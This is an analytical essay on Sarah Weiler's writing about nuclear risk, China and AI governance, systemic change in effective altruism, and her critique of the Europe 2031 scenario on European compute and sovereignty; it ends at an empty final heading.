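# Sarah Weiler on whose perspectives shape AI risk and governance

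## Who Sarah Weiler is and what the charge of bias claims

Sarah Weiler is a foreign-policy researcher who writes about nuclear risk, the geopolitics of artificial intelligence (AI), and how people argue for policies whose effects nobody can reliably predict. She publishes mostly on the Effective Altruism Forum. Her University of Strathclyde profile lists her as a doctoral candidate studying whether "evidence-informed foreign policy" is possible and what it would look like. She plans to read across several disciplines, examine how existing foreign-policy recommendations use evidence, and talk to practitioners. Her earlier projects covered China studies, nuclear policy, disaster risk management, social movements and the governance of emerging technologies. Her forum profile also lists her as a research analyst at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and places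 her in Innsbruck, Austria. Neither profile gives dates for these positions.

Critics of AI risk research complain that a narrow group of people in a few rich countries decides what the danger is and what everyone else should do about it. Several of Weiler's works bear on this complaint: a set of essays on nuclear risk from 2022, a reading list on China and AI that she helped to compile, a critical response to the fictional scenario *Europe 2031*, and a co-written sequence on systemic change from 2026.

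Much of this writing addresses effective altruism (EA), a movement and research community that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. Its members often compare problems by how large they are, how much extra effort would help, and how few people already work on them. Many hold some version of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists therefore give great weight to existential risks, which are events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and they count advanced AI among them. AI governance consists of the laws, institutions, norms and company practices that steer how AI is built and used. Many people with no tie to EA also work on it, but the movement took up the subject early and still supplies many of its researchers.

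### Three claims inside one charge

"North-Atlantic bias" is a convenient name for the complaint that a field's people, questions and assumptions come mainly from North America and Western Europe, and that its conclusions are worse as a result. The complaint combines claims about participation, agenda and quality, and each needs its own kind of evidence. A headcount can establish who takes part. To show that the agenda is skewed, a critic would have to compare what the field studies with what people in, say, Nairobi or Jakarta would want it to study. The claim about quality is the hardest to support. A critic would need to identify a particular conclusion, find an assumption behind it that people elsewhere would have rejected, and give some reason to think they would have been right.

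Participation is the easiest to check. Effective altruists survey their own movement, and in the early 2020s more than 70 per cent of respondents were white, more than 70 per cent were male, and the most common countries of residence were the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and Canada. The same five countries led in earlier years. Since they include Australia, the label "North Atlantic" is loose. The survey reaches people who identify with the movement and choose to answer, and they only partly overlap with the AI governance field. Still, the critics are plainly right about participation in effective altruism itself.

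A field whose researchers live in only a few places does not necessarily reach worse conclusions. If every researcher who thinks advanced AI could escape human control lived in California, they could still be right, because the answer depends on how the systems behave. A group from forty countries could also share a mistake if its members trained at the same few universities. Where researchers live plausibly matters more when a question requires local knowledge, such as how a ministry in Beijing makes decisions. It may also matter when evidence is lacking and researchers rely on background beliefs, which is the situation Weiler writes about most.

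None of Weiler's forum posts sets out the charge of North-Atlantic bias, but her 2022 sequence, *Wrapping my head around the nuclear risks cause area*, comes closest. She wrote parts of it during a summer fellowship at the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative. One write-up lists questions that anyone working on nuclear risk ought to answer, including what existing scholarship gets wrong. On that question she cites Evelyn Goh's 2019 article on American bias in the study of international relations and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's article of the same year on American political science and nuclear weapons. She also cites Piki Ish-Shalom, who partly blames simplistic academic theories of modernisation for the Kennedy and Johnson administrations' harmful attempts to promote development abroad. This last example is the kind the quality claim needs, because it links an assumption to a policy and the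 policy to a harm. But Weiler cites these works as reasons for scrutiny without arguing for their conclusions, and she is writing about nuclear weapons rather than AI.

### Judgement where the numbers run out

*A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* (2022) shows her way of reasoning most clearly. During the fellowship, she had encountered the view that nuclear weapons matter to a committed longtermist only to the extent that they threaten humanity's existence. On that view, effort should go into preventing the worst wars, which might throw up enough soot to block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide, or into preparing for the aftermath. The claim that "small-scale nuclear conflict essentially doesn't matter to us" shook her. She argued instead for preventing any use of nuclear weapons in war.

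Part of the argument appeals to longtermists' own concern for the long-term future. A single use of a nuclear weapon could escalate into a full exchange, weaken norms against violence, or leave states so distrustful of each other that they race to build dangerous technologies, including advanced AI. Another part concerns the side effects of focusing on the worst case. This focus takes money and attention away from prevention, and when respected people describe some nuclear wars as minor, they may erode the taboo that has helped restrain leaders since 1945.

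Weiler also argues that nobody can put a defensible probability on what would follow a first use, and this claim matters most for her later work. A first use might bring retaliation or restraint. The sight of the damage might strengthen the taboo, or the precedent might break it. Researchers have almost no relevant data and no reliable theory for estimating the odds, and people who prepare for the aftermath get no feedback on whether their preparations would work. Weiler anticipates the objection that preventing a first use is just as uncertain. She answers that prevention at least starts from the present world, which people know something about, whereas preparation has to succeed in a world that the first detonation may have changed beyond recognition.

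One exchange in the comments shows what she objects to. Weiler had worried that plans for surviving a nuclear winter might create moral hazard by making leaders less anxious to avoid one. A commenter who had co-written research on emergency food supplies estimated the size of this effect. When scientists discovered the nuclear winter effect in the 1980s, the expected death toll of a war rose from hundreds of millions to billions, an increase of roughly 1,000 per cent. Arsenals then shrank by about 20 per cent while the Cold War was still on. Since the scrapped warheads would have hit less populated targets, potential damage fell by perhaps 10 per cent. The commenter divided 10 by 1,000 and concluded that moral hazard would reduce the benefit of food preparation by about 1 per cent.

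Weiler rejected nearly every link in the argument. She saw no strong reason to attribute the 20 per cent cut to nuclear winter research, and no basis for guessing how arsenals would have changed if governments had been stockpiling food at the time. She also didn't think anyone could rule out that fear of famine restrains leaders in a crisis. Without those links, she wrote, people have to fall back on "fundamental worldview-level beliefs (or intuitions)", which she called very frustrating. A worldview-level assumption, in this sense, is a basic belief about how politics or the world works that a policy conclusion depends on and that the available evidence cannot settle.

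She granted that a cost-effectiveness estimate can be informative when the result is stark and holds when the inputs change, and she accepted the same commenter's case for emergency food research as an example. But she objects that cost-effectiveness estimates in general need a complete list of consequences before anyone can weigh them, and that in complex systems compiling that list is the hard part. She says analysts then refine the figures for a few direct effects and neglect the rest.

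Oscar Delaney, another commenter, thought she had gone wrong at this step. He pointed out that predicting whether a start-up will succeed is complex too, yet some investors do it better than others. He expected people and institutions that give up probabilities to do systematically worse than those that try their best. Weiler replied that investors place many bets and learn from the results, which nobody working on nuclear war can do. She accepted that forecasters perform better with probabilities on well-defined questions that soon resolve. But she disputed that this carries over to decisions, because in some cases "high decision quality is not a neat function of explicit predictive ability".

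Delaney proposed a trial that would train one random group in probability, give another a curriculum of Weiler's choosing, and compare their forecasts a year later. He admitted that the design favoured his side because it scored people on probability forecasts. A third commenter, Noah Scales, listed ways to forecast without probabilities, such as working backwards from a feared outcome to the conditions it would require. Weiler found the ideas interesting but thought they still tested prediction on questions with a short list of known answers. Nobody in the thread found a test of decision quality that both sides could accept.

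Delaney makes a good point that Weiler does not fully answer. A funder who puts prevention ahead of preparation is relying on some estimate of their value, written or not, and a written estimate is easier for others to criticize. Weiler would rather admit the ignorance and decide with it in mind, which is a sound attitude but gives the funder little guidance. She also concedes that she can hardly imagine evidence that would remove her worry about moral hazard. On a narrower point, she seems to be right that skill at forecasting questions that resolve within a year is weak evidence of skill at listing the consequences of an event with no close precedent.

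If worldview-level beliefs matter this much, so do their origins, and Weiler is unusually open about the origins of her own. After Delaney warned of motivated reasoning, she added a note saying that she was averse to the worst-case focus before she had arguments against it. She suggests that casual talk of nuclear war may alarm her because she grew up in a progressive, educated part of Austrian society, where she learned that trivialising language had helped to make mass atrocity possible. Other things would alarm people with different backgrounds. One can infer that analysts with similar upbringings may share such a belief without noticing it, and that no dataset would expose it. Weiler does not draw this conclusion about geography, which applies to her as much as to anyone she criticises.

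The essay contains one geographical example. Among the phrases that disturbed Weiler was "the likely irrelevance of India-Pakistan war scenarios". She objects to the moral numbing, not to who was speaking. But the phrase shows how ranking dangers by existential risk can take a war between two countries with well over a billion people between them off the agenda. Aron, a commenter from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a group that studies food supply after catastrophes, disagreed with Weiler about preparation but shared her concern here. He estimated that even a war too small to cause a full nuclear winter could kill around a billion people through famine and its knock-on effects if the world had not prepared.

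### Who names the root cause

The 2026 sequence *Has systemic change been neglected by EA?* examines whether effective altruists misdiagnose problems by treating them one at a time. Weiler wrote it with a small group of volunteers who had worked on it for about three years without funding, so its claims belong to the group. In the second post, *Systemic change*, the group defines the term as transforming a whole system, rather than improving its parts piecemeal, by acting on the root cause of a problem. They ask organisations to pay attention to root causes, indirect effects, feedback loops and power.

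The sequence comes closest to the charge of bias when it discusses power. The group asks whether an intervention gives power to the people it is meant to help or only solves problems for them. It argues that discrimination inside organisations keeps affected people from sharing local knowledge that would make the work more effective. It also recalls an older criticism of development aid, that donors present their projects as neutral technical fixes while reshaping local politics. The group chose to give higher marks to organisations that disperse power, a value judgement that it discloses.

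The post had given the unfair distribution of resources for medicine and protective equipment as a root cause of malaria. A reader named Tobias replied that the most plausible root-cause solution was a gene drive, a genetic change engineered to spread through the wild mosquito population. That would be a technical fix, as smallpox eradication largely was. Weiler and Tobias identified different root causes of the same disease because they had different kinds of remedy in mind. Weiler then offered women's suffrage as a systemic change that addressed a root cause, but noticed that it had not entirely removed political inequality or women's disadvantages, and conceded that "addressing a root cause" is ill-defined.

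The group wrote a questionnaire to find out how systemic existing work is, and had people score organisations from 0 to 3 based only on each organisation's website. The scorers were group members and volunteers from Slack channels and an effective altruism forum on Reddit. The final sample held 16 organisations in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risk, with three to six ratings each. Staff at seven organisations also filled in a version about their own organisation. The outside scores averaged 1.4, and no organisation scored above 1.93.

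| Dimension | Average outside score (0–3) | Agreement between raters | Staff score, seven organisations | Outside score in the staff comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power dynamics | 0.97 | 0.27 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Systems thinking and risk awareness | 1.51 | 0.27 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Root causes | 1.59 | 0.19 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The agreement column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The values are low, and clearer instructions between test rounds did not raise them much. The survey as a whole had a high internal consistency of 0.90, so the problem was that different people applied the questions differently. Agreement was lowest on which organisations were tackling root causes, a notion Tobias had questioned, even though the raters came largely from one movement and read the same websites.

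The authors therefore decline to generalise beyond their sample or to explain differences between causes. They add that organisations write their websites for donors and political allies, and may leave out root causes that these readers already take for granted. The low score for power therefore only suggests that effective altruist organisations rarely present their work in terms of power. Staff rated their own organisations higher on every dimension, by the widest margin on power. Some of the gap may come from the staff form, which used a shorter scale that the group had to rescale. The rest could reflect inside knowledge or loyalty to an employer, and seven replies are too few to tell which.

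## China: learning how another AI power governs

Arguments about whether American AI companies should slow down, or which chips China should be able to buy, depend partly on what people in Beijing intend. Weiler's main contribution on this subject is a reading list on China and AI, which she compiled with Gabriel Wagner, Saad Siddiqui and Sarah Godek. It grew out of a six-week discussion group in 2023, run by an online network for people who work on China and on the problems that effective altruists care about. The four published the list in February 2024 and updated it in mid-2025. They meant it as a starting point for people who want to study the subject in depth, and they expect that most of these readers cannot read Chinese easily.

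The list has more than two hundred entries. It starts with how the Communist Party and the state make policy, then covers AI regulations, technical standards and ethics rules. Later sections deal with China's diplomacy on AI, competition and cooperation with the West, the views of Chinese scientists, companies, soldiers and citizens, and the computing power, data, money and talent that go into AI. An appendix covers the American chip export controls of 2022 and 2023 and China's response. The compilers made only a cursory search for sources on algorithms, capital and talent, and they knew of no systematic study of what China spends on AI safety.

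The compilers describe themselves as non-Chinese volunteers with backgrounds in China studies. They warn that readers who don't know Chinese and haven't lived in China should be cautious about forming strong views from a few English texts. Machine translation can miss why an official chose one word over another, and the government's own English versions sometimes differ in meaning from the Chinese. The compilers also distrust claims that "China" does or wants something, because ministries, companies and party officials have different aims.

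### Whose voices the list carries

A reading list can present what Chinese people themselves argue, or it can add to what Western analysts know about China. The table counts entries in three sections to show which of these the list mostly does. It sorts them by the author's or publisher's institution rather than by surname, since many analysts with Chinese names work for American think tanks. Official English versions of Chinese documents count as Chinese, and the translation column holds Chinese texts that a third party put into English. Interviews count under the outlet that ran them. Chapters listed separately count separately, repeats within a section count once, and links inside the compilers' notes do not count. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that explains Chinese AI safety largely to foreign readers, has its own column because the result depends on how it is classified.

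| Section of the list | Entries | Chinese authors or institutions | Concordia AI | Translations | Foreign or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views on AI risk (military part left out) | 31 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 18 |
| Diplomacy and dialogue | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| China's own international initiatives | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Of the 50 entries, 29 come from foreign and international sources and 10 come from Chinese sources other than Concordia. Six of those 10 are government documents. Readers can therefore learn the foreign ministry's position directly, but they mostly learn about Chinese scientists, companies and citizens from other people's summaries.

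The count somewhat understates the Chinese material. One of the translations is a Concordia database with articles by about ten Chinese scientists, and the list ends with Chinese-language news sites and WeChat accounts. Still, given its intended audience, the list mainly improves Western knowledge about China. Better-informed analysts make fewer mistakes wherever they live, so this helps the quality of conclusions, but it does little to increase participation. Updates to the list can have the same effect. When a reader suggested two newer works on American chip controls, both by Western analysts, Weiler replied that the compilers had added them.

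The list also includes a December 2022 write-up of interviews with 15 researchers who study China. Two of the list's compilers helped write it. Wagner posted it, and a commenter thanked "Gabriel, Sarah, and Isla", but two of the compilers are called Sarah. Weiler's background in China studies is consistent with her being the Sarah thanked, but doesn't confirm it.

Twelve interviewees worked at universities and three at think tanks, mostly in the Netherlands, Denmark and the United Kingdom, with one in the United States. Twelve of the interviewees were men. The authors found most of them through their own networks and do not present the answers as an expert consensus.

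Several interviewees complained that foreigners treat China as a single actor or set out to judge it before they understand it. One was tired of students who explain Chinese behaviour by citing Confucianism instead of data. Another objected to the assumption that China must follow the European and American course, in which prosperity produces a plural society, then interest groups and finally competing parties. People who make the charge of bias need to identify assumptions like this one, which underlay the expectation that trade would bring multi-party elections to China.

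One interviewee said that Chinese professors often train in the West and understand its political thinking, while few Western scholars understand Chinese political thinking equally well. Another criticised British universities for reading lists dominated by non-Chinese authors. The compilers' own list also relies heavily on non-Chinese authors.

The interviewees advised learning Chinese, spending time in the country, working with Chinese colleagues and specifying which part of the state or society a claim is about. They often disagreed on other points. Some thought standard social-science methods should work in China as they do elsewhere, while others said that a theory built around election campaigns doesn't suit a country without them. Some said that everyone who works on China censors themselves to keep access. One disagreed, saying that academic journals publish plenty that the Party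 would never allow, and another described a Western editor who wanted a harsher chapter than the evidence warranted.

80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation close to the effective altruism movement, had called for "China specialists", but nobody calls for America specialists. The paper says this is not necessarily a mistake, but that effective altruists should explain why China should be the exception.

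### Does Beijing take catastrophic risk seriously?

Much AI policy depends on whether China's government takes catastrophic AI risk seriously, and the list contains evidence on both sides. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in 2024 that Chinese views on AI safety were changing quickly. He found growing concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Other Carnegie researchers described in 2025 how leading Chinese experts set up a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Xue Lan, who chairs the science ministry's committee on AI ethics, co-wrote a 2023 paper on the dangers of advanced AI with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent Western researchers.

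Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, add that a think tank under China's industry ministry published safety commitments that several leading Chinese developers signed. They also point to the American and Chinese presidents' November 2024 agreement to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

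Other entries give less reason for confidence. In 2023 China's main fund for basic science offered six projects 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) each, and only two of the six eligible research directions dealt directly with AI safety. The compilers call this a very small funding stream and suspect that companies spend more. Two groups of Chinese scholars have drafted a comprehensive AI law, but the legislature's plan for 2025 did not include one. China does have binding rules for generative AI, but analysts on the list disagree about whether these slow companies down, and much of the accompanying standard concerns what chatbots may say.

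Some of the uncertainty comes from how outsiders read Chinese texts. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, implied in 2022 that China wanted AGI to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. The compilers reply that the policies quoted in the report look more like plans to win market share for Chinese companies. When the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, discussed the subject in 2023, it used a phrase that can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI.

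The new institute and the co-written papers are good evidence that influential Chinese scientists are worried, but weaker evidence of what the leadership thinks. Scientists who publish abroad know what language their foreign colleagues expect, and a government can let experts found an institute without giving anything up. The nuclear agreement comes from the top, but it was an easy promise to make if neither government wanted to hand launch decisions to a machine. None of this evidence, which runs to the summer of 2025, shows Chinese leaders making a large sacrifice to reduce catastrophic risk.

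If China's leaders do worry about the danger and are not racing towards AGI, an American push for AGI could start the race its supporters want to win. A 2025 debate in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* gives this view some support. It pointed to heavy Chinese investment in applications of AI but little sign of a coordinated state push for AGI. If China's leaders discount the danger and are racing, American restraint would give up a lead without making anyone much safer, and the case for chip controls would be stronger. If they are worried but unwilling to trust Washington, more statements of concern would achieve little, while ways to check each other's promises would be very useful.

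The compilers are sceptical of the idea of an AI arms race, and their list leans that way, though it includes hawkish works. They put several influential American works, among them Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument for a government AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, under a heading about people who take the arms race as a premise, and say that such works perpetuate the idea. Their scepticism fits Weiler's later objection to treating an AI race as inevitable.

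### What rivals could do together

Weiler did not co-write the study of cooperation, but Siddiqui, her fellow compiler, is one of its two lead authors. None of its 22 authors lists a Chinese institution as an affiliation, so the study is a largely Western estimate of what both sides could accept. American and Chinese researchers already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, but the two governments have cooperated far less. In 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

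Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways in which joint safety research could backfire:

- It could make AI more capable in general. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for instance, makes it more useful as well as safer.
- It could help the weaker side to catch up.
- It could expose secrets outside AI, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give a hostile partner the chance to plant a hidden flaw, or to misuse shared resources.

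They consider research on verification one of the easier areas. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Since one side already knows the answer and the other only confirms it, the work need not produce new capabilities. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft overhead with sensors of an agreed resolution. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a partner who helps design a checking method could build in a way to cheat it. They suggest developing such methods in public and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

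The paper also assesses shared protocols favorably. Governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, what level of risk makes a model unacceptable, or standards for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Most of this means writing down what both sides already know. Countries do bend standards to their own advantage, and the paper gives Chinese conduct in telecommunications as an example, but it regards this as an exception.

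They worry more about shared infrastructure and joint evaluations. A partner could use shared computers to build something harmful, and tests of whether a model can help make biological or nuclear weapons involve state secrets. They don't advise against either, but they leave the benefits of each area for others to study, which limits how much a government can learn from the ranking. For example, a common definition of an AI incident may be low-risk partly because it would change so little.

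A sceptic could accept all of this and still expect rivalry to prevent any important cooperation. The United States restricts chip exports to stay ahead, and a government with that aim has reason to refuse any project that narrows the gap. In 2025 it put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, although the academy's founder had said publicly that AI systems should never be able to deceive people. Cheating on an agreement would also be tempting if advanced AI could bring a decisive military advantage. Even a small violation might be enough to gain that advantage, so inspectors would have to catch nearly everything, yet Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for verifying the use of computing power are nascent. Agreements can also collapse. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

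The Cold War offers some evidence against the strongest version of this argument. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. An accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too, and the design was simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues think a technique that reliably stopped AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval might be shared for similar reasons, provided it revealed no commercial or military secrets. Detailed tests for biological weapons would be much harder to share on those terms.

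## Europe: the dispute over the Europe 2031 scenario

The European Union is a middle power in AI, meaning a state or bloc with real influence other than the United States or China. It has a large, rich market and detailed AI laws, but few of the world's AI data centres, and its companies' models trail far behind the best. In June 2026 a small group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, most of them Dutch or German, published *Europe 2031*, a story about where this position could lead.

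Europe 2031 follows Caroline Dubois, a European Commission official who cannot get her superiors to take AI seriously, and her friend Christian Vogt, a German founder who has moved to Silicon Valley. The chapters up to mid-2026 retell real events, and the rest is invented. In 2027 criminals use a freely downloadable AI model in a wave of ransomware attacks, and the United States and China respond by banning open versions of the most capable models. In 2029 computing capacity runs short and Washington rations it by country. Most of Europe is placed in the second tier, and American cloud companies halve its allocation. A year later the leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories. By 2031 Europe's last asset is ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs, and the White House demands control of it. European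 leaders can accept American protection, side with China or face decline alone.

The authors want readers to find this future plausible enough to prevent, though they don't offer it as a prediction. Their main proposal is to build far more compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) in Europe. They also recommend a coalition of middle powers, looser job protection with better support for displaced workers, and investment in robotics.

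### How data centres would become leverage

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's current share of the world's AI compute at about 5 per cent. In the forecast, that share rises to 8 per cent in 2028 and then falls to slightly above 5 per cent in 2031. The forecast measures compute by the electricity it draws, and projects that the world total will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370. Europe could therefore grow from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031 and still have roughly its current share. These figures depend on companies building most of what they have announced. The website AI World charted 101 publicly known European projects and found that a few very large ones account for much of the projection.

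The authors want Europe to aim for 15 per cent instead.

| Region | Share in 2031 on current plans | Share in 2031 if Europe changes course |
|---|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% | about 60% |
| China | about 15% | about 13.5% |
| Europe | slightly above 5% | 15% |
| Rest of the world | about 11% | slightly lower |

Fifteen per cent would be about 55 gigawatts. Frederike Kaltheuner, who advises the AI Now Institute and studies Europe's AI market, calculates in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* (2026) that running this much capacity around the clock would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024. Her comparison slightly overstates the extra demand, since *Europe 2031* projects 21 gigawatts anyway. The other 34 would use about 300 terawatt-hours a year, which is still a very large amount to add in five years.

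The argument for doing this starts from the weakness of Europe's usual leverage, its market. Daan Juijn, a co-author of the scenario, explained in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026) that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, relies on American companies not wanting to lose European customers. If compute becomes very scarce, Juijn expects those companies to have little reason to keep serving Europe, presumably because they could sell everything they have elsewhere.

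If 15 per cent of the world's compute stood in places such as France, Norway and Portugal, American companies would have invested in it and would need its output, while European governments would have physical access to the buildings. If Washington threatened to cut Europe off from a model, Europe could threaten to shut the data centres down. Maximilian Negele, another co-author, called this "a very strong bargaining chip" in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* He thinks of sovereignty as mutual dependency, where neither side can suddenly cut the other off. Europe could then agree to leave the data centres running in return for guaranteed access to frontier models, and might find it easier to enforce its own rules.

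### A worldview inside a story

Weiler (2026), in a response also titled *Europe 2031*, shares the authors' frustration with slow European institutions and thinks the scenario may bring about some improvement. But she objects that it presents only one risk, that Europe becomes a vassal of whoever rents it AI, and one set of solutions, mainly data centres. She thinks that choosing these over other risks and remedies requires value judgements and empirical hunches, as policy advice always does. She wants authors to state such judgements openly and thinks a captivating story hides them. She fears that publishing the scenario will have done more harm than good if readers treat it as the end of the discussion.

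To show that the choice of story is arbitrary, Weiler sketches two others that she considers equally defensible. In one, Europe gives up its standards for a data-centre boom and neglects global efforts to slow AI down, yet remains under American power. In the other, cheaper copies of frontier models appear so quickly that American export controls do little damage to European industry. She infers that the authors chose their story because they put deregulation's quick gains above its long-term social and environmental risks, see competition as inevitable, and accept the dangers of rapid AI development.

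Weiler objects to hidden worldviews. She does not say that the authors hold theirs because of where they live or work, so any geographic reading of her post is an inference. Europe 2031's *About* page (2026) gives some support for that reading. In it, the authors say they want to explain "what Silicon Valley is seeing and Europe is not", and that the clearest signals about AI's future come from Silicon Valley elites, whose claims Europeans should scrutinise but not dismiss. A critic could conclude that European writers have brought Californian assumptions to Brussels, but the dispute is largely among Europeans, so nationality explains little of it.

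### The four assumptions

Weiler lists four assumptions behind the data-centre plan and says her quick list is not exhaustive. First, she doubts that data centres would make Europe autonomous while the leading AI companies remain American. The authors know about this problem. Juijn told Science|Business that he would prefer European owners, but that this is no longer realistic and Europe needs an interim solution while it builds its own cloud sector. The plan would also require European jurisdiction over the infrastructure and guaranteed access to frontier models. Negele adds that compute will matter even if models become interchangeable, because it determines how many of them a country can run. One could add that Europe could use the machines to run open models in a crisis.

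However, the European Commission has found that the "sovereign cloud" services American companies sell do not remove the reach of foreign law or the risk of disruption. Kaltheuner adds that the scenario undermines its own security guarantees, since Washington halves Europe's compute in 2029 as a routine response to scarcity. This criticism is a little unfair, because the Europe of the story never built the leverage that the authors recommend. But shutting down data centres would probably also hurt European hospitals and companies that use them. Even if the plan succeeds, the United States will have four times Europe's compute, as well as the AI companies and their models. Weiler's objection remains strong, because European data centres would give Europe some bargaining power but not autonomy.

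Weiler also questions the assumption that the build-out would either leave the pace of AI development unchanged or speed it up acceptably. The authors have a good answer on pace, which is that chip factories already work at close to full capacity, so a chip installed in Portugal is one fewer for Virginia. But they concede in a note to the forecast that data centres might come online sooner if European sites could connect to power faster, and they don't know how large this effect would be or even its direction. Negele says that American cloud companies are already building their own gas plants, which suggests that electricity is holding them back as well as chips. The authors also want Europe to invest in semiconductors, which could eventually raise the chip supply they treat as fixed, so Weiler's objection is weak for the next few years and stronger after that. As for whether a faster pace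 would be acceptable, the authors can hardly call it harmless when they say that advanced AI could lead to human extinction.

Her third target is the belief that material assets are the only real instrument of power. As she words it, this criticism is unfair. Europe 2031 supports the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models and expresses hope that a coalition with countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea could mediate between Washington and Beijing. It argues that law and diplomacy work only if Europe has something that others need. This is reasonable, but it depends heavily on Juijn's forecast that compute will be scarce. If compute turns out to be plentiful, American companies will still want European customers, and the threat of losing them will still give European regulators power. The coalition also fits awkwardly with the compute target, because its members would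 be competing for the same chips.

The last assumption is that the conflict is between countries, when it may be between a few dominant companies and everybody else. The authors list extreme concentration of power among the ways AI could go badly wrong, and in their story a handful of people in San Francisco, Washington and Beijing decide humanity's future. Negele told Jahangir that he did not want a few "tech oligarchs" to own all the capital and compute, and that the authors had left the subject out to keep the story simple.

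But the remedy would bring those same companies more business. In the same interview, Kaltheuner pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, distribute the leading models and compete with the European firms that build on them. She would start by making it easier for customers to switch suppliers and by asking whether one company should operate at every level. Negele was open to this approach and thought it compatible with the scenario's five recommendations, but none of them includes it. Of Weiler's four objections, this one has been answered least.

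### An alarm or an argument?

A commenter called EffectiveAdvocate replied that Weiler was judging the scenario by the wrong standard, because it was meant to make people act, like a fire alarm, and not to inform them like a fire-safety report. The commenter also asked whether she had seen any less debate since it came out. Weiler agreed that stories can inspire action but thought that ill-considered action was worse than none. The authors discuss uncertainty in their summary and FAQ, but she expected most readers to remember the story, whose epilogue suggests that Europe already knows what to do. She said that it was too early to tell what effects the scenario had had, and that she was not in Brussels.

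The little available evidence is mixed. One of the scenario's authors has debated a critic in public, and Kaltheuner probably would not have written her long reply without the scenario. On the other hand, Kaltheuner says that within weeks, participants in the closed-door meetings she attended had moved from asking how Europe could become sovereign to assuming that it needed frontier access, whatever that required. She says participants would quietly tell her afterwards that they wanted to understand the matter better. This is one critic's impression, but it describes the effect Weiler feared.

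EffectiveAdvocate also said that "Europe 2031" was deliberately limited to European agency and left open what Europe should do with it. Weiler accepted that limit but objected to separating means from ends. She argued that a build-out run by American companies could speed up AI, make those companies more powerful and weaken European standards, whatever Europe hoped to do with its agency later. When another commenter, David Mathers, asked which standards she meant, she named environmental and labour protections. She admitted that she had done no serious research on the question and was relying on her general view of how companies lobby. "Europe 2031" does ask for special economic zones and "radically streamlined permitting", which gives her worry some basis.

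Finally, the commenter argued that Europe needs agency before it can do anything about concentrated power or international coordination. Weiler wants a capable Europe too, but she thinks Europe 2031 falls into what she calls the same trap as Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, by assuming that a race is inevitable and that the best option is to finish near the front, whatever the consequences. She adds that this is a trap only from her own worldview, which she wants people to contest as well.

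The assumption does deserve an argument. The evidence on whether China's government is racing towards AGI is mixed, and a Europe that has staked its economy on a race will find it harder to call for a slowdown. But Weiler has not shown that the race can be stopped. She asks how the world could overcome the coordination problem but doesn't answer, though she never promised to. If the US and China would race whatever Europe did, European restraint would achieve little. Her list of questions also gives little help to an official who has to decide on a power connection this year.

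The commenter pmanen was much harsher about the scenario. pmanen wrote that the American government and technology companies were already lobbying the EU to loosen its digital rules, so it was odd to recommend deregulation as a defence against American pressure. pmanen added that a data centre in Ireland with American chips, models and management would tie Europe to the United States for decades. EffectiveAdvocate replied that loosening digital rules was different from speeding up building permits, and that they knew of no American interest in the permits. They also suggested that an economy that grew by using American AI might serve Europe's interests as well as America's. pmanen called this a fair point.

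pmanen also suggested that staying unaligned might be a strength. Europe gets on better with the United States and China than they do with each other, AI companies need its customers, and both rivals depend on ASML. In the story these advantages count for little because pmanen thinks the authors imagine a race with a single ranking and a single winner. In a world with several good suppliers they would count for a lot. pmanen presented this as a question outside their specialty, but went on to identify what has to be true for the scenario to work:

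- Economies without the very best model suffer devastating losses.
- No rival's model is close enough to soften the blow.
- AI stops short of a superintelligence that would create such abundance that economic competition no longer mattered.
- All this is likely enough to justify reordering Europe's laws and economy.

This list is more useful than most of the exchange because evidence on the first two conditions could emerge fairly soon. Weiler largely agreed with pmanen's substantive criticisms but rejected the suggestion that the scenario's authors were arguing in bad faith. She knows several of them and is confident that Silicon Valley has not bought them. The authors say they took no money from the AI industry, although one works at Google DeepMind and another is a venture capitalist.

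### The Fable order

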